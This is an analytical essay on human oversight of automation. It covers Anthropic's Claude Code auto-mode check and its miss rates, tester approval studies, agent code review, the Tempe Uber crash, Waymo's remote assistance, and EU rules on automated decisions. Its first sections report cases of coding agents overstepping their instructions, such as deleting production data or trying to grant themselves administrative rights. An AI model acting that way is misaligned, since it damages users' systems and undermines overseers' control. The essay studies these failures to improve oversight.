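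If the auto-mode check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A user who watches the session and can interrupt it is on the loop. Someone who starts an agent in the evening and goes to bed is out of the loop for every action the check allows.

An automated check can also stop harmless work. When Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But on a separate set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted this increase in return for far fewer interruptions.

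According to the break-even formula, a check with these final rates prevents more errors than it causes if more than about 1 in 200 actions is dangerous. The check is worth having even when dangerous actions are much rarer than that, because a wrong block usually just makes the agent try once more, while a deletion the check misses may destroy a company's data.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a set of changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Asking the user is most valuable in these cases, because the user knows what they meant and the model has to infer it.

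### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare the automated check with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Each used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the check.

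The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The check blocked 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which can be used to work out the rest of this table.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A cautious company might want to let a command run only if both the person and the check allow it. In the study, that arrangement would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. If each session had contained 40 prompts, the testers would have answered about 42,000 prompts to stop six dangerous commands that the check had missed.

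A person can improve the results of an equally or more accurate machine if the two make mistakes on different cases. Here the testers and the check mostly failed on the same ones. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, but would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the check's. The commands that the check missed were probably harder for people to recognise too, perhaps because they looked more like something the user might have wanted.

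Testers also did worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance did not change. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the main reason for the low catch rate, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. If testers had caught 17% of the dangerous commands that the check missed throughout each session, testers and the check together would still have stopped only about 91% of dangerous commands.

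### How far to trust these results

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that can run for hours without stopping. It also designed the study around "clearly dangerous" commands, which should be the easiest for an automated check to catch. On the 52 real cases in the earlier test, the check caught 83%, which is only slightly lower.

The testers were probably less careful than developers would be at work, because they had no project of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. On the other hand, every session in the study contained a dangerous command. Such commands are much rarer in ordinary work, so automation bias has more time to develop there. These differences could easily change the catch rate by a few percentage points, or even double it, but people would have to catch more than six times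 as many dangerous commands to match the check.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the check refused harmless commands in this study, although a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier figure of 0.4% shows that the check was much more selective than that, at least on the work of Anthropic's own staff. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that includes both justified and mistaken blocks.

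Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions for review, and the account owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. An AI model graded each session on how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also had the higher rate at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

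Unlike the tester study, this comparison covers real work with real consequences. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on riskier systems. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in about 0.63 and 0.72 of every 1,000 sessions respectively, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic has not published the flagging rates, so the comparison supports the tester study only weakly. Randomly assigning developers to a mode in their own projects would give a much better answer.

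### Limiting what the agent can do

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people cannot safely approve an agent's actions every few steps. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) points out that a check that stops 89% of dangerous commands lets 11% through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

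The check's 11% miss rate matters more as agents do more work. If a company's agents attempted 1,000 dangerous commands a year and the check performed as it did in the study, about 110 would run. People like the testers would let through about 860, so the check is far better, but one of the 110 could still destroy something irreplaceable. An agent that works on a copy of the customer database cannot delete the original, even if a person or the check approves a dangerous command.

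Restricting access also has drawbacks. Anthropic notes that developers have to configure an isolated environment for each new capability the agent needs, and that tasks requiring a network connection break the isolation. A developer who wants an agent to repair a live website eventually has to give it some access to that website. Restrictions work best where the agent does not need the dangerous permission. In one internal incident Anthropic describes, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to set up full administrative control. The check stopped it, but an agent without the power to grant administrative rights could not have made that mistake.

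### Whether agents make their overseers worse

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that the problem lies in how companies design and deploy agents, and that companies should do far more to support the person overseeing an agent. The paper extends Bainbridge's ironies of automation to agents and sums up the result as "oversight degrades the overseer". Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Samir Passi is at the research institute Data & Society.

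They argue that users want to finish a task but also have to judge whether each step towards it is safe. Judging well requires remembering the agent's plan, following what it has done and anticipating what the next command will change. Agents spread this information across plans, logs and messages, and produce it faster than anyone can read it. Users respond by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Their own coding skills also fade from lack of use.

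Mitchell and colleagues describe another danger, which Bainbridge's process plants did not have. Developers often train AI models on people's approvals. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, a company that treats those approvals as signs of success may train its agents to produce confident summaries that discourage closer reading. Later users would then find the agents even harder to oversee. This feedback loop is plausible, but the paper presents it only as a possibility and does not measure it.

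They propose six groups of remedies:

- **Friction at important moments.** Users would record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what would change their mind.
- **Fewer and better decisions.** The agent would work freely within set limits, then present a finished batch of changes for review. Software would check whatever does not need human judgement.
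- **Monitoring of the overseers.** An organisation would plant known errors to see whether people catch them, and watch for reviews that get faster while approval rates stay the same.
- **Training.** Developers would regularly work without AI and practise noticing when their attention slips.
- **Limits on workload.** Overseers would take breaks, work in shifts and rotate between tasks.
- **Suitable roles.** The person who approves the work would have the right expertise, would not benefit from approving it, and would not have to meet targets that reward speed.

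This position paper does not test these remedies together on coding agents, but the tester study suggests which are most promising. Breaks and shifts address fatigue, but even testers who had seen few prompts caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Recording a view first did not help doctors in the heart-sound trial, and writing down an expected command before each prompt would be tedious for developers. Presenting fewer, larger decisions has better support, because users engage much more with plans than with individual prompts.

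Planting errors, as Anthropic did with its testers, would at least measure the share of errors that people catch. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff. People may also adapt to what the employer measures. For example, a developer who knows that quick approvals look bad can wait ten seconds before clicking without reading any more of the command.

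Mitchell and colleagues also reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is working. They say better explanations would help, but people have to pay attention to an explanation too, and a convincing one can increase misplaced trust. A third objection is that training will eventually make AI systems so reliable that they don't need a vigilant overseer. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on ratings from inattentive people could make the problem worse.

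These replies leave open what to do if an automated check already provides much better oversight than the user. Mitchell and colleagues treat such checks as a supplement to human review. For individual commands, Anthropic's results suggest that human review is the supplement, since people added six catches to the check's 937. Anyone who wants to keep people in the loop there would need to show that better design helps them catch more of the commands that the check misses. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is more persuasive for decisions that depend on what the user wants or on how the software should work in five years.

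### Where developers still keep people

Asking a user to approve an agent's plan is useful because the user can read it once, before the agent has done anything, and correct a misunderstanding that would otherwise affect every later step. But approving a plan is not the same as approving the commands that follow. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, yet a sensible plan to "update the customer records" could still lead to a command that overwrites the wrong ones.

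Most organisations also have some form of code review. A developer or an agent submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before anyone merges it into the shared code. The colleague may ask for corrections or reject the changes. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates three-quarters of Google's new code and that human developers review it. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents work overnight and engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning.

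Code review avoids several problems of the permission prompt. The reviewer sees related changes together, can take time over them and need not be the person who wanted the task finished. The code has no effect on customers until someone merges and releases it. Review improves accountability as well as performance, because a named colleague has accepted the change and can later explain why. But because review happens after the code is written, it cannot prevent the agent from running a harmful command while writing it, such as one that deletes a database.

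There is good evidence that reviewers do more than click "approve". In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events to compare how work changed at 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They found that agents made developers more productive at writing code, but the companies' software output did not rise to match because human review had become the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A French news article, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, puts the increase in review time at 49%, apparently from the same study.

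The extra revisions could mean that agents write worse code, that reviewers are stricter with it, or both. In each case reviewers are changing the result, which most users who answer permission prompts don't do. Auto mode may make the review bottleneck worse. Anthropic reports that its users on team and company plans submit about 25% more pull requests with auto mode, and people have to review them. An organisation that stops having people approve commands may need to spend the time it saves on code review.

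Many projects merge code from agents without human review. Amplifying, which tracks the use of coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, examined 268 merged pull requests from agents in established public projects. Only 45.5% had a human reviewer. The sample is small, and some people may have read the code without leaving a record, but the figure suggests that a person does not always review AI-written code before it is merged.

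Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though people in one study missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if such reviews are rare and deliberate. An engineer who approves one database change a week, with a colleague present and a backup ready, works under very different conditions from a tester facing a fiftieth routine prompt. The engineer may also know things that no check could reveal, such as that the finance team is closing its accounts that afternoon. Accountability is another reason for human review, since customers who lose their data will want someone to explain the decision. But Anthropic has not measured how well people perform in these reviews. An engineer without enough time and information to refuse the change would only be a moral crumple zone, blamed for a decision they did not really control.

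People also do more than check the finished work. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, even though AI wrote most of the code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also concludes that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. A developer who chooses which bug to fix, or tells the agent halfway through to use a simpler method, steers the change without correcting an error, so the 88% is not the share of changes that the AI would have got wrong. The person supplies the purpose and the agent writes most of the code, which resembles the division of labour that went with better results in the experiments on people and AI.

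## Safety drivers and remote operators of self-driving cars

A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving test car, watches the road and takes over if the software makes a mistake. Unlike a developer who answers a coding agent's permission prompts, a safety driver is on the loop: the software acts without waiting for approval, and the driver may have only a second or two to step in. Companies use safety drivers for performance, but the drivers can also be held accountable. After a test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was the only person prosecutors charged. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, now runs its taxis without anyone at the wheel, and some unions and city politicians want to put people back behind it.

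### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

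| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that it will stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
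| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up shortly afterwards |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software detected Herzberg early enough but could not predict her path across the road. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Uber had also not designed it to expect people to cross outside pedestrian crossings. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told investigators that they often encountered people doing this.

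Uber's design also limited when the car could brake hard. In an emergency, the software waited one second so that a false alarm would not make the car brake violently. The car then braked hard only if this could avoid the collision. If a crash was unavoidable, the car slowed down gently, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The safety driver received no alert when the one-second wait began.

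The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

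That left Vasquez as the main protection in an emergency, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Uber could have discovered the problem from the camera that faced the safety driver in each car, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second employee in each car, which let it run more cars but left nobody else in the car to notice when a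 driver stopped watching the road. The self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan.

The NTSB, which looks for causes and does not assign blame, named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of safety drivers and failure to deal with complacency; Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing; and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

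The legal consequences were less evenly spread. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, says that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and took more than 90 test cars off Arizona's roads. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but in September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and The Independent reported that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

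### The moral crumple zone in aviation

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the nearest operator, who may still have made real mistakes.

Elish's main example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and two fairly young pilots had to fly the plane themselves. They had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they fly. One of them pulled the nose up, and the wings lost lift, which is called a stall. The remedy is to push the nose down.

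The aircraft's design made the mistake harder to correct. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to cause the problem. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

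French investigators described the pilots' errors and also problems with the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

Aviation rules can encourage the same misplaced blame. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has by definition worked correctly, so the failure can only be the pilot's. Automation has still made flying much safer overall, and Elish does not argue against it.

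Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technicians that it had delivered no dose. The public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are more likely right after a highly publicised accident, and when the operator could see that something was wrong. Within days of the Tempe crash, television stations showed video of Vasquez looking down, and the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. The NTSB published its full account of Uber's failings 20 months after the crash.

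### Blame, control and the duties of a paid monitor

It seems unjust to punish someone for an outcome that other people largely determined. Uber, not Vasquez, decided to suppress the car's braking, disable Volvo's safety system and remove the second employee. Changing any one of those decisions might have saved Herzberg.

Blaming the operator can also remove the pressure to improve the system. A company that can attribute a crash to one careless employee can dismiss that employee and leave the design of its other cars unchanged, so the next safety driver has the same dull job with automatic emergency braking still switched off.

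When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's emergency braking active, removed the one-second wait, put two employees in each car and installed cameras that raised an alert when a driver looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber resumed testing after Arizona had suspended its testing there and after outside reviewers and federal investigators had examined its practices. The improvements are good evidence for investigating more than the person nearest the accident, but they do not show that prosecuting Vasquez, which came later, made anyone safer.

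The opposing argument is that a paid, trained monitor has duties and bears some responsibility for failing to carry them out. Vasquez had completed a three-week training programme that included practice with jaywalking pedestrians, and had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber banned phone use while driving and could dismiss drivers for it. She had a clear view of the road and working brakes. She therefore had access to the facts and the power to change the outcome, which Sterz and colleagues list among the conditions for effective oversight.

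This distinguishes her from the pilots of Flight 447, who were trying to save the aircraft but misunderstood what it was doing. Tempe is therefore a weaker example of a moral crumple zone than Elish's account implies, understandably, since Elish wrote before the NTSB had published its full findings.

Self-control is the condition most in doubt. The NTSB, like Bainbridge, considers people very poor at monitoring automation for failures. But this cannot fully excuse Vasquez, because her phone began streaming before the car reached a public road. The boredom of that drive therefore did not cause the distraction, although months of uneventful loops may have convinced her that it was safe.

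Vasquez should have watched the road, and Uber, which had already caught 18 safety drivers using phones, should have expected that some drivers would not. The criminal penalty is hard to defend because it reflected only her failure.

### What Waymo's remote staff do

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project. Elish recounts that the project changed direction after deciding it could not reasonably solve the handover problem, in which a car does nearly all the driving but a person must take over in the hardest moments. Waymo's taxis now drive without a safety driver, and people help remotely.

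In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts asked seven self-driving companies how their remote staff work. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published two weeks later, says that the company's remote agents do not watch the cars continuously. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request to an agent, who answers a question or suggests a path around an obstacle. The software keeps driving and may reject the advice.

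These agents are not on the loop, because nobody is watching a particular car, ready to intervene. If a car stops and cannot continue until an agent answers, that agent is in the loop for that one decision. But an answer takes several seconds, so nobody can intervene in time when a child runs into the road.

Agents cannot steer a Waymo remotely in traffic. In its reply to Markey, the company described a tool that lets a specialist in the United States make a car stopped in a lane of a fast road move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. By February, staff had used this tool only in training. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that Tesla gives its remote staff more control, allowing them to drive a car at up to 10 mph.

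Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. They worked roughly 11,800 hours a week for 400,000 rides, or 29 hours per 1,000 rides. Human taxi drivers would need 250 hours for 1,000 rides even if each ride took only 15 minutes. The agents are therefore not secretly doing the AI's work, unlike the hidden workers who completed purchases or typed in orders for some AI products. The 29 hours exclude the work of mechanics, cleaners and others who keep the service running.

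All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help, and the rate remains unknown. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. That is a good reason to also publish the share of requests in which an agent's answer changed what the car did, but it does not justify withholding both figures.

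Markey's investigation also found that half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a local driving licence, not an American one. None of the other companies uses staff abroad. Messages take a median of 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and an agent abroad, compared with 150 within the United States. The extra delay matters much less for advice, which takes seconds to give, than it would if the agents drove the cars.

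The quality of the advice is a bigger concern. Every company said its software would ignore dangerous suggestions, but Markey's report cites an NTSB investigation in which a Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has urged federal safety officials to investigate.

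Driverless trucks also use remote help. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that remote staff at the trucking company Aurora can only advise, and that a truck whose request goes unanswered will make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway.

### Crash rates without a driver

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, published an independent comparison of crash rates for Waymo's robotaxis and human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. At the human rate, those miles would have produced about 203 crashes instead of 64.

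Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), its crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identified Austin as the exception to the overall result.

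Waymo's own figures are newer and cover more driving. The company estimated how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance and subtracted its own. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries, and Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) gives the distance as 271 million miles. A reduction of 841 crashes, or 82%, implies that Waymo expected about 1,026 such crashes from human drivers and had about 185 itself. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

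The result depends on the human benchmark. A fair benchmark has to cover the same kinds of road, because city streets are more dangerous per mile than motorways. It also has to count the same kinds of crash, which is difficult because human drivers often don't report minor bumps. Crashes with injuries are a better basis for comparison because they are more likely to be reported. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is sceptical of the insurers' study because crash data on self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Human averages also include drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's lead over a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller. But these problems would have to be very large to account for a reduction of 82%, and the independent study supports the same conclusion.

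None of these comparisons tests whether a safety driver would make a Waymo even safer, but the figures suggest how hard that job would be. Waymo's cars had 185 crashes with injuries in 271 million miles, or about one every 1.5 million miles. Someone monitoring a car full-time at an average of 20 mph would wait more than 35 years for one. They would see smaller mistakes more often, but they would have to stay ready all that time for a crash with injuries, and in some of those crashes another driver would be at fault.

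A good average can also hide a serious weakness. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that in November California ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways, after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101. Cars that run the same software can share a fault, so a mistake at one set of roadworks may be repeated at the next. However, there was no driver to blame, and the order applied to the company, which could fix the problem.

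### Laws that would put a person back on board

California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained safety operator aboard driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, campaigned for the bills, citing safety and jobs, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In 2023 he argued that state regulators already had enough authority over the trucks, and ordered a review of how to soften the effect on employment.

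Some cities have since considered rules for self-driving taxis. In 2025, Boston councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator for self-driving vehicles, and Minneapolis was discussing a similar plan in September 2026. Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, reports that safety is a major reason for the Minneapolis proposal, but that protecting drivers' jobs is a bigger one.

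The safety argument is that a person can take over when the software fails. This argument is weak for taxis like Waymo's, which already crash less than human drivers do, and the Tempe crash showed how unreliable people become when their only task is to watch. It is stronger for heavy trucks, which do more damage in a crash and do not have a comparable safety record. A person aboard a truck can also do work that does not require split-second attention, such as checking the load or putting out warning triangles after a breakdown. California's freeway order is a reason for caution about fast roads, but the state responded by restricting where the cars could drive, which does not depend on anyone staying alert.

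Drivers and their unions argue that self-driving cars threaten jobs, and the threat to their income is real. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta blames Waymo for falling pay. Waymo responds to such concerns by pointing to the mechanics, electricians and depot staff it needs, but those jobs may go to different people, and a taxi driver who loses work may not find more.

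If all 3,000 Waymos were on the road at once, a law requiring a person in each would put 3,000 people to work at a time, compared with about 70 remote agents now. Companies resist such a requirement because a driver's pay is a large part of the cost of a taxi ride. Passengers would bear some of that cost through higher fares, and if fewer of them chose a Waymo over a human-driven car, the rule could increase injuries.

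A city may still decide that drivers' incomes are worth protecting. It could then compare the rule with alternatives, such as a tax on driverless rides that pays for retraining or income support. Presenting the rule as a safety measure makes that comparison harder. It also makes the person aboard officially responsible for preventing crashes, even though the city put them there to preserve a job, and after a fatal crash prosecutors could treat them as Arizona treated Vasquez. A law meant to protect jobs should therefore state what the person aboard has to do and limit their liability to those duties.

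## The right to human review of automated decisions in Europe

In the European Union, companies and public authorities generally may not let software alone make decisions that seriously affect someone, such as whether to grant a loan, a job or benefits. The rule applies even if the software makes fewer mistakes than people do. Its main purpose is accountability, meaning that somebody should be able to look at a person's case, listen to them and answer for the result. In the EU's newer AI Act, the case for human oversight rests more on performance, because the people who oversee a system are meant to prevent harm.

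### Decisions that software may not make alone

The rule is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained that Article 22 applies when three conditions hold:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone or to predict, for instance, their health, finances or performance at work.
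3. The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, as when a website automatically refuses a credit application.

The court called this a prohibition in principle, so a company can break the rule even if nobody complains.

A company may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin.

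Article 22 can therefore give humans two different roles. If no exception applies, a human has to be in the loop. But if a customer has consented to automated claims handling, an insurer's AI may refuse a €3,000 claim for water damage with no human in the loop, and a claims handler looks at the file only if the customer asks.

The rule covers decisions based "solely" on automation, so a company might try to avoid it by paying someone to click "confirm" on every decision. A researcher who testified to Canadian parliamentarians (openparliament.ca) called this "quasi-automation" and described people who look at a decision for three to five seconds. The researcher cited guidelines from European data protection authorities, which count human involvement only if it is meaningful. On this account, the person needs enough time, training and support to understand the decision. The Dutch data protection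 authority, the AP, has since drafted more detailed advice on when intervention is meaningful, in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

### The SCHUFA judgment

*OQ v Land Hessen* made this workaround much less reliable. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that supplies lenders with scores estimating how likely people are to repay. It scores people by assigning them to groups with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as others in their group have.

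A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but said the factors it used and their weights were trade secrets. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, decided on loans. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

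The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It read the term "decision" as including the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that software produced the score, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection that could have left OQ without a useful explanation from either SCHUFA or the bank. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty under Article 22 to explain how it had calculated the score. The bank might have that duty, but it generally would not have the information.

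Having a loan officer nominally sign off on a refusal no longer helps, because the score already counts as the decision and no person takes part in calculating it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment the same way, noting that even if people were involved at the banks, they followed the scores for almost all credit decisions. The judgment does not make credit scoring illegal, but SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, since the relevant statute regulated how companies use scores and not how they create them.

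The judgment leaves it somewhat unclear when a company relies too heavily on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website for legal commentary, pointed out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders do. The CJEU did not say what percentage of low-scoring applicants a lender would have to refuse, and that percentage alone would not show how much the scores affected its decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have refused 90 of them without seeing the scores, the scores made little difference. If they would have refused only 40, the scores determined the other 57 refusals. A bank could find out by having officers assess a sample of applications before they see the scores.

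The case also involved two separate companies, so an insurer that runs its own AI and has its own handler sign each refusal is in a different position. But the court's concern about companies circumventing Article 22 seems just as relevant there.

EU legislators may still change Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The proposal is part of a larger package on data and privacy. The member states agreed their position on the package in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations between the EU institutions come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

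### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who receives public benefits. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The developer has to design the system so that people can oversee it, and the organisation using it has to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

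At a bank whose AI scores loan applicants, the overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. **Understand and monitor the system.** They should know, for instance, that the AI learned from very few self-employed applicants, and notice if its refusals double after an update.
2. **Stay aware of automation bias.** The article names this tendency and mentions systems that make recommendations to people as a particular concern.
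3. **Interpret the output correctly.** A score of 70 might mean a 70% chance of repayment or a better score than 70% of applicants.
4. **Depart from the output.** They can decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its result.
5. **Intervene or stop it.** A stop button or similar procedure must bring the system to a safe halt.

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so having someone monitor the system and able to step in may be enough. A bank could therefore follow Article 14 and still break Article 22 of the GDPR if nobody is meaningfully involved in refusing credit and no exception applies.

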